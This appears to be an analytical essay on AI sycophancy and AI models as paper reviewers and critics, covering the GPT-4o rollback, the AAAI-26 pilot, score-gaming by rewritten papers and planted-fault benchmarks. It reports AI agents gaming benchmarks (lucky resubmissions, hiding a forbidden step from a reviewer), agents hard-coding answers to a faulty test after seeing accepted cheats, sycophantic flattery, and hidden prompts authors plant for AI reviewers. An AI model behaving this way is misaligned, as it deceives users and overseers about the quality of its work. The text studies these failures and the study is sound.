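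The update included changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had thought each change beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and users' ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed one change at a time, so the size of each change's contribution is unknown.

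Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

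The users' approval in the trial wasn't independent evidence, because the developers had just trained the model to win it. The testers' unease was the only sign in OpenAI's account that didn't come from a score.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for direct user feedback. The trial will help only if OpenAI asks users about more than whether they liked the answers.

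In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy for quality, since a student may stay happy for years with a tutor who never mentions a serious weakness.

### What flattery does to users

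*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would have made the advice worse.

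However, the comparison was with a model that avoided sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one told to be more sycophantic.

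The ordinary chatbot was biased, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought users who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 of a standard deviation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive these users further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this benefit but didn't leave users further apart than having no chatbot would have.

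Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments. Allowing for flattery works only if people know how biased their critic is, and participants who used AI less often did benefit less. Advice about an investment also differs from comments on a novel someone spent three years writing, and the study didn't test whether people allow for flattery when the feedback is on their own work.

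Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is evidence against the fear that competition for users must make models steadily more flattering, although developers may already have settled near the level users like best.

### Training sycophancy out

Developers can also train against sycophancy once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared the results. One of the ten failures they worked on was giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

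For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two full runs, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Across all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

The agents were themselves pursuing a proxy, so Chen and colleagues tried to make it hard to game. They required improvement on three to five tests at once and multiplied the results, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement. Using several tests mattered because methods that the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

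Monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, deliberately exploiting the noise behind the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Others copied the format of a test in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one such attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its ranking.

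These results are encouraging for kinds of sycophancy that people already know how to test for, but they provide less evidence about subtler kinds, such as leaving out the one criticism that would upset an author.

### Approval as permission

Approval can also mislead a model without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor programs to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could still pass by cheating, for example by making the program return the expected wrong answer in that one case.

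Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their colleagues' programs, which an automated test had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a colleague's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The test acted as the critic, and its acceptance was the proxy for correct code. Like the new clerks at Kerr's insurance company, the agents did what was accepted rather than what they had been asked to do.

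To test whether the approval itself mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the record. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Telling lone agents that programs passing the tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they had no example to copy. But approval explained only part of the cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated, probably because the example showed them a method that worked.

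A colleague's warning helped much more if it came before the cheat was approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

Most of these experiments used one model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Working in teams therefore doesn't make the habit unavoidable, but a developer who tests each agent alone could miss it.

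### How far the comparison with managers goes

A manager raises a rating from 2 to 3 to avoid a difficult meeting or keep a bonus. A model has neither motive, but training turns raters' taste for agreeable answers into a habit. Training rewards accuracy only as far as raters notice mistakes, and they notice fewer when they have three minutes and the subject is hard. A manager may feel uneasy about an error that nobody else will notice, but a reward model trained only on raters' choices can't penalise an error that the raters missed.

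Some remedies for human critics therefore don't work for AI models. Anonymous or simultaneous ratings protect a critic from retaliation, but models don't flatter to avoid retaliation. Hiding the author's identity is more promising. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a student will get franker comments by not saying who wrote the essay or whether they think it is good.

Training also tries far more options than a manager does. A manager may try a few ways of wording an appraisal, whereas Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments chose among as many as 60,000 answers. With that many candidates, a flaw in the measure that few people would find can decide the result, as the 2% of extravagant praise did in the example. A lenient model may also misjudge the work of millions of people, compared with the one team a lenient manager misleads, and because its errors lean in the same direction,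 asking it again won't average them out.

A model is much easier to test than a manager. Researchers can show it the same essay a thousand times and change only one sentence about the author, whereas a manager would remember the first reading. Developers can also restore an earlier version within a day, as OpenAI did. But they have to look for the problem first, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release checks didn't include the test that Sharma and colleagues had published 18 months earlier.

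## AI systems as reviewers of research

An AI model that can comment on a student's essay can also referee a scientific paper. Conferences are tempted to use AI referees because submissions are growing faster than the supply of human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them.

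### Official and unofficial use

Conferences disagree about how much referees may use language models. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that NeurIPS banned the models from the main reviewing tasks in 2025, while ICLR let referees write reviews with them in 2026. ICML 2026 ran a strict rule and a looser one side by side, and used specially marked PDFs to catch referees who broke the strict one. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and therefore rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions.

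Baumann and colleagues consider such a ban impossible to enforce. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) points out that even a perfect detector wouldn't be enough to enforce it, because a referee can always say that the model only polished a draft.

At ICLR 2026, the detection company Pangram classified 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues checked these labels against complaints from authors. They searched nearly 160,000 comments and found 58 that accused a particular review of being AI-written. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and 2 fully human.

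This is reassuring, but it mainly shows that Pangram and suspicious authors pick out the same reviews. Pangram put its labels online, so some authors may have looked them up before complaining. The check also can't show how often Pangram wrongly flags a human review that nobody complained about. An earlier test by other researchers is better evidence on that question. It found almost no false alarms among reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT existed. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of the other reviews, only about 600 of its 15,899 labels would be wrong, and the true share would still be about 20%.

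The 21% is a share of texts, though, and is weak evidence of how much work the referees did. A referee who read the paper closely and had a model write up their notes might get the same label as one who never opened the paper.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

In an official trial, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human referees. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

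A language model tends to write a poor review when asked for one in a single request, so Biswas and colleagues divided the work into stages. The system examined in turn the paper's "story" (the framing of its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics, and search the web for earlier work to assess the paper's significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected whatever was flagged.

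Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and on average they preferred the AI reviews on six of the nine. The biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

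There is reason to discount the preference somewhat. In the study of NeurIPS reviews described earlier, authors rated a review 1.4 points lower on a 7-point scale when it recommended rejection. AAAI's AI reviews couldn't recommend rejection, so only the human reviews risked that penalty. This may be why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

The mix of judges also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the questionnaire responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors score every review half a point lower than committee members, this difference alone would give the AI reviews an advantage of about 0.18 points in the overall averages. That is too small to explain the largest gaps, but it would matter for the smaller ones.

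Among committee members surveyed, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly, followed by nitpicking and excessive length, which cause trouble for chairs in human reviews too.

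### Planted faults in AAAI papers

Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a review. They had a language model plant faults in papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time, and a judging model decided whether each review identified the fault. The table gives the share of faults found by a single request to the model, by the one stage designed for that kind of fault, and by the full system.

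| Kind of fault | Number planted | Single request | Matching stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Dividing the work clearly helped, except with significance. The stage for significance found 82 faults, but the final review included only 69. The system evidently lost some criticism when it condensed its findings, and respondents said the reviews lacked this kind of criticism.

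The benchmark counts faults found and ignores false alarms. A system that made fifty complaints about every paper would do well, even if forty-nine were wrong. Human referees didn't take the test, so the result doesn't show whether 64% is better than they would do. Models may also find it easier to spot the kinds of faults that another model would plant.

### Against unusually good human reviews

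*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews of a much higher standard than those of overworked conference referees. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a colleague's full draft before journal submission and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors surveyed, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

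The collection had 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, reviewed every paper twice, once with only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a prompt written for the task and access to web search. GPT-5.5, made by OpenAI, then compared the AI and human reviews. It first decided from the paper alone which topics were relevant, so that reviews of a paper without figures wouldn't be compared on that topic. It compared every pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

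King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, also judged ten randomly chosen pairs. Turner reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) that they chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements.

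The judges may have rewarded length or polish. King and Worthington tested for this, unlike the study of AI feedback at ICLR 2025 in its main analysis. According to Turner, the AI reviews kept their advantage when compared only with human reviews of similar length, and when a model rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. The judge had originally ranked the reviews overall without seeing the papers, so it couldn't tell whether a plausible criticism was true. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the judge still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it had the full papers.

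Models from different companies may have similar tastes, so using a judge from another company helps less than it seems to. That makes the editors' verdicts important, but there are few of them. If all three editors saw the same ten pairs, the AI review won a majority in at least eight. Editors with no preference would produce a result that lopsided about 5% of the time. Li doubts that editors who hadn't studied the papers closely could judge how deep a review went. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays similar doubts about their expertise and complaints that the papers were almost all quantitative and that a language model generated the judging criteria. Erz nevertheless thinks language models are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts.

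The lower rate of incorrect claims is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on taste. But a correct claim can be trivial, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved more after AI reviews than after human ones. They also didn't test how well AI reviews help an editor decide what to publish. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, so the study compared AI and human reviews as sources of advice.

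Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI-written reviews above human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which.

### The cost of answering every point

Authors who ask for advice can ignore comments they find unhelpful, but in ordinary journal review they usually have to answer every one. Li's main objection is that none of these studies tested AI reviews under that rule. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points about a single paper, a list that a referee may generate in a few minutes. If only 5 of 30 points matter and each reply takes an hour, the authors will spend 25 hours answering the rest, even if all 25 are accurate.

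Li also cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, whereas the AAAI authors mostly preferred the AI reviews. Both studies could be right, since they involved different systems, different research fields and probably different human referees. Li notes that AAAI didn't require its authors to reply to the AI review point by point, and concedes that authors may simply like whichever review asks less of them. That would bias their ratings, but they do lose hours to trivial points.

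AI reviews can be shorter. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a reviewing tool that makes an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper, compared with 11.1 and 18.6 for two rival tools. Its precision, roughly the share of its criticisms that are good, was 95.5%, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for the rivals. These results come from the researchers' own benchmark, and a short list can leave out important problems, but authors who have to answer every criticism would probably prefer a shorter list.

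### Inflated scores and similar reviews

AAAI did not ask for scores, which avoided one problem, that AI models can score papers much higher than human referees do. Baumann and colleagues had AI models score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while human referees had given the same papers 4.3. On ICLR's scale a 6 is just good enough to accept, so both models' average scores were high enough for acceptance, even though their instructions described them as having "incredibly high standards".

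If a model added the same amount to every score, chairs could subtract it, but the scores would still need to rank the papers sensibly. The evidence on whether they do is more ambiguous than Baumann and colleagues suggest. They call the correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores weak, but two human referees agreed about as weakly, with a correlation of 0.14 on these papers and 0.18 across the whole conference. The two AI models agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.49.

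That agreement could mean that the models measure quality more reliably than people do, or that their scores reflect shared tastes unrelated to quality. If quality were the only thing any two referees' scores had in common, the correlation between an AI score and a human one would be about √(0.14 × 0.49), or 0.26. GPT-5.1's correlation with the human scores was 0.26 and Claude's was 0.12. Only Claude's is lower than expected, which suggests some shared taste, but with only 60 papers the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

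Baumann and colleagues also used a standard measure of text similarity to compare the reviews' wording. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI models wrote them and 0.81 when people did. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of a sample of real ICLR reviews. If three referees ask the same stock questions, the chairs learn little from the second and third.

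But these AI reviewers all had the same instructions, which makes their reviews more alike. Among the real ICLR reviews, those labelled AI-generated were only slightly more similar to one another than the rest (0.486 against 0.467). The gap shrank when Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of similar length, and grew a little when they looked only at the weaknesses and questions. Reviewers can also use similar wording to express different opinions.

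### Acceptance as a yardstick

As further evidence against AI reviews, Baumann and colleagues report that AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions less well than human scores did. They used 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review, again according to Pangram's labels. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. With AI scores the figure is 71%.

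But the chairs saw these scores when they made their decisions. Suppose every paper gets three human scores and one AI score, all random numbers, and the chairs accept papers based on the average of the four. The human average will correlate at 0.87 with the average the chairs used, and the AI score at only 0.50, although none of the scores contains any information about quality. The human scores predict the decisions better in this case only because there are more of them.

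The ICLR results fit this explanation quite well. When Baumann and colleagues kept only papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the gap narrowed from 11 percentage points to 5. The best predictor was the average of all the reviews, as we would expect if the chairs had used them all. Chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written. Doing so might have been wise, but it would lower the AI figure whether or not the scores were accurate.

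A fair test needs a measure that the scores didn't help to produce. The CMU researchers consider agreement with acceptance decisions a shallow proxy, so they asked expert scientists to judge individual criticisms instead. By their measure of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human referee on 48.6% of papers.

### Higher scores for the same science

For their other main result, which doesn't depend on acceptance decisions, Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 papers to score higher with AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, with no new experiments. Ordinary rewriting breaks no rule, but some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection.

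Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point after rewriting. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented results and another a theorem without a proof. An AI reviewer that rewards such additions is failing badly, though in a different way from one swayed by confident prose.

Two other studies controlled the changes more tightly. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, allowed changes to how a paper presented its work but kept the data, figures, equations and proofs fixed. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tried several degrees of editing on submissions to a reviewing service for language research, and had the model score unchanged papers a second time for comparison.

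| Study | What changed | Reviewing models | Papers | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Any of the text, sometimes with invented content | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | Up 0.45 on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Framing and discussion, with the evidence fixed | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Over 500 | Up 1.21 out of 10 |
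| Hatzel and colleagues | Cosmetic edits only | Qwen3.6-35B | 984 | 36% rose, 22% fell |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Nothing | Qwen3.6-35B | 984 | 27% rose, 28% fell |

The last row shows that about 27% of scores would have risen anyway, so cosmetic editing added roughly 9 percentage points to reach the 36%, a real but small effect. Hatzel and colleagues also tried instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues', without the parts that invited changes of substance, and found no significant effect by their strict standard. Letting the editing model invent evidence didn't raise scores significantly across all the papers either, perhaps because the model rarely did so or because the additions made papers inconsistent.

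Yang and colleagues found much larger gains, with about three-quarters of papers rising by at least a point. Because they kept the best version from several attempts, part of the increase may reflect lucky scores, an instance of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They limited this effect by collecting several reviews of each version. Changing how a paper presented its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences. Drawing attention to strengths reliably led to more favorable reviews from the models, but explaining away weaknesses often backfired.

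They also found that AI reviewers can mistake discussing a limitation for fixing it. If the tutoring paper added a thoughtful page on the fact that its schools had volunteered, it would deserve some credit for honesty, but the comparison between schools would be just as unsound.

None of the three studies had human referees score the papers before and after, so they can't show that people are harder to sway. Clearer writing probably raises human scores too, and sometimes it should. But when the reviewer is an AI, authors can test a paper on the same or a similar model as often as they like before submitting it, which they can't do with an anonymous referee.

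AI reviewers can also give the same paper different scores. Hatzel and colleagues ran four models three times on each paper with identical instructions. The three scores weren't all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they differed by more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 for 22.1%. Averaging repeated runs would remove much of this variation, but changing the instructions made a bigger difference to accuracy, and no set of instructions was best for every model. The most accurate combination of model and instructions missed the average human score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5.

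### Advice and decisions

There is a good case for authors using AI reviews as advice, preferably before they submit. King and Worthington's comparison tested almost exactly this use, and the AAAI benchmark shows that a well-built system can find many real faults. Mistakes do little harm, because authors know their own paper and can ignore a bad suggestion. Turner reports that Paul Bloom, a psychologist who edits a journal, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting.

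There is also a reasonable case for giving chairs an AI review without a score, as AAAI did, provided that human referees still read the paper. The review may catch an error in a proof that nobody else checked. If it doesn't mention the paper's importance, that shouldn't count for or against the paper.

Letting AI scores decide acceptance has much weaker support. The scores are too high, they vary with the instructions, and authors can raise them without improving the science. Human scores are poor too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of what the other accepted. But averaging scores works best when referees make different mistakes, as people partly do. If half the variance in AI reviewers' errors comes from biases they share, averaging four of their scores would reduce the variance only to 62.5% of a single reviewer's, compared with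 25% for four independent referees. Adding more AI reviewers could not reduce it below 50%.

King and Worthington suggest a compromise, which Turner describes. A journal would publish an official prompt, and authors would use it to revise their paper, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would compare this review with a second one generated from a private prompt and call in human referees for hard cases. Authors would have to explain only the points they dispute, which partly answers Li's objection. But publishing the prompt also encourages authors to revise until the AI review is favourable, as happened in the rewriting studies, so the editor shouldn't treat a favourable final review as evidence that the paper is sound.

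The private prompt is meant to guard against this, but Baumann and colleagues demand that conferences publish their prompts so that outsiders can check them for bias. A conference could meet both aims by publishing its prompt after making its decisions and writing a new one for the next year.

Baumann and colleagues recommend two conference experiments, both running in 2026, as models. NeurIPS randomly assigns referees to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured help, and chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP, a conference on language research, shows authors an AI review only after they have replied to the human ones, asks them how accurate and relevant it is, and keeps it out of the acceptance decision. Both experiments will again measure reviews by people's opinions of them. Testing whether AI advice improves research would require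 giving some authors AI reviews and others human ones, then having experts who don't know which authors got which look for errors in the revised papers.

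## Testing critics against known faults and rewarding honest reports

Planting faults in a paper, as the AAAI-26 benchmark did, lets researchers judge a review without asking anyone's opinion of it. A review can't score well just by being long or polite, but its score depends on whether the researchers also count its wrong complaints.

### Finds and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of the planted faults that a critic finds. *Precision* is the share of the critic's points that are correct. Suppose researchers plant ten faults in the tutoring paper and get two reviews. The long review makes 30 points and finds 8 of the faults. The short one makes 8 points and finds 6.

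| | Long review | Short review |
|---|---|---|
| Points made | 30 | 8 |
| Planted faults found | 8 | 6 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision, if only planted faults count | 27% | 75% |
| Other real faults found | 10 | 1 |
| Precision, if all real faults count | 60% | 88% |

An organiser who counts only the faults found will prefer the long review. This rewards padding, because an extra point never lowers recall and may raise it by luck. Suppose a stock complaint, such as "the sample is small", has a 5% chance of naming a fault that the short review missed. Adding 40 different complaints like this to the short review would raise its count by about two, enough to match the long review.

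The fourth row understates precision because any point that doesn't match a planted fault counts as wrong, even though the paper also had faults of its own. If experts check the unmatched points and find 10 correct in the long review and 1 in the short review, precision rises to the figures in the last row.

The correction can change which review is better. When only planted faults count, the long review has 2 more finds and 20 more points that match no planted fault, so it is better only if missing a fault is over ten times as bad as a false alarm. When all real faults count, it has 11 more finds and 11 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a fault is even slightly worse than a false alarm. But experts had to check 24 points by hand to make the correction, which is the work that planting faults was supposed to save them.

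### What human referees miss

The fictitious manuscript mentioned earlier, which a medical journal sent to its referees, comes from Callaham and colleagues' *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (1998). Editors had rated 4,161 reviews by 395 referees on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 124 referees who reviewed the manuscript, average ratings correlated with the number of planted faults reported (r = 0.53), and highly rated referees reported about twice as many as poorly rated ones.

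The result gives some support to research that measures quality by editors' ratings. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) used ratings of 2,856 reviews to look for the kinds of training and experience that make a good referee. Most of those they examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, predicted very little. But a correlation of 0.53 means the ratings account for only about 28% of the variation in faults found, so training could have improved fault-finding somewhat without editors noticing.

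Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test at another medical journal, the *BMJ*. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that they also removed anything that identified the original authors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each report, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the report (29% to 33%). Training some of the referees between papers made little difference. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, apparently describing the same study, says that nearly a quarter of referees found one error or none.

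Journals use several referees partly because each one misses a lot. If three referees each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64% of them. In practice they would probably find fewer, because referees tend to find the same easy errors. In all three papers, referees most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments.

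These tests count what referees report, which may be less than they notice. A referee who saw an error and left it out to avoid an argument gets the same score as one who never saw it. Schroter's referees didn't know that the papers contained planted errors, but they had agreed to take part in a study, so they had less reason than usual to withhold criticism. The test may therefore overstate how much criticism an editor normally receives.

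### Models trained to criticise

OpenAI began training language models as critics a few years before conferences tried them as referees. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written criticisms. The models' criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had inserted to mislead.

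Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could explain the flaw. They found evidence that even large models had relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't express in their criticisms. The effect on the reader is the same as when a human critic withholds what they know.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as though they had just discovered it. Other contractors then compared criticisms of the programs, considering whether each one mentioned the planted bug, whether it invented problems or dwelt on trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to train CriticGPT.

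The critic found more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But it also invented bugs, and a convincing false alarm can lead a programmer to break working code.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off. They had the model write many criticisms of the same program, then chose the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each problem it raised. Suppose one criticism scores 2.0 and raises three problems, while a second scores 1.4 and raises six. With a bonus of 0.1 per problem, the first wins by 2.3 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the second wins by 3.2 to 2.9. With larger bonuses, the critic caught more bugs but also made up more problems and raised more nitpicks. Having people check the critic's complaints was part of the solution, since people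 working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, and for some proposals it uses experts' judgements as the correct answers. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, identified only 5.4% of the weak proposals and approved all the sound ones. With harsher instructions, it identified 55.6% of the weak proposals but approved 74.4% of the sound ones.

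The harsher critic is better at telling weak proposals from sound ones, since the average of the two figures rises from 53% to 65%. Whether anyone should use it depends on how common weak proposals are. If 100 proposals in 1,000 are weak, it will condemn about 56 of them along with 230 sound ones, so its precision, the share of condemned proposals that are weak, is under 20%. If half are weak, its precision is about 68%. Researchers usually choose how many faults to plant, so the precision they measure may not carry over to a journal where serious faults are rarer.

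### Errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial reviewing tools review the papers. An AI judge decided whether each comment matched a planted error. The table gives results for seven of the systems.

| System | Comments on the ten papers | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Finds per 100 comments |
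|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 356 | 60 | 17 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 305 | 57 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 227 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 42 | 21 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 125 | 30 | 24 |

Systems that found more errors generally made more comments, as in the example with the long and short reviews. But the number of comments doesn't fully explain the ranking, since GPT-5.5 made 192 more comments without its reasoning step than with it and found slightly fewer errors. The last column is a rough lower limit on precision, because nobody checked whether the other comments identified real faults in the original papers.

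Together, all the systems found 93 of the errors. Running the same model three times found nothing new, whereas different models often found different errors. An editor who wants a second AI opinion should therefore use a different model. But the eleven systems in Litvak's full results made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, and somebody would have to read those and remove the duplicates.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A good referee would ask about this, but a critic has to know what belongs in a paper to notice that something is missing.

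The models found the first batch of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder with subtler ones, often created by deleting text. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems on the same errors than for estimating how many errors a system finds in ordinary papers. GPT-5.5's score of 71 doesn't mean that it finds 71% of them. Even when comparing systems, Litvak warns against reading anything into gaps of a few points.

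### Errors in clinical trials

Brian and colleagues (2026) repeated Schroter's test with 15 language models. They used the original manuscripts and a new set of trials published in 2026, in which they planted the same 14 kinds of error. The weakest model found 53% of the errors, compared with about 27% for the referees in 2008. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and up to 99% in the newer papers.

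Schroter's results had been public for 18 years, so models might have memorised the errors in the old manuscripts. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the new papers, which helps to rule this out. But a model that had memorised the 2008 study would still have learned what kinds of error to look for.

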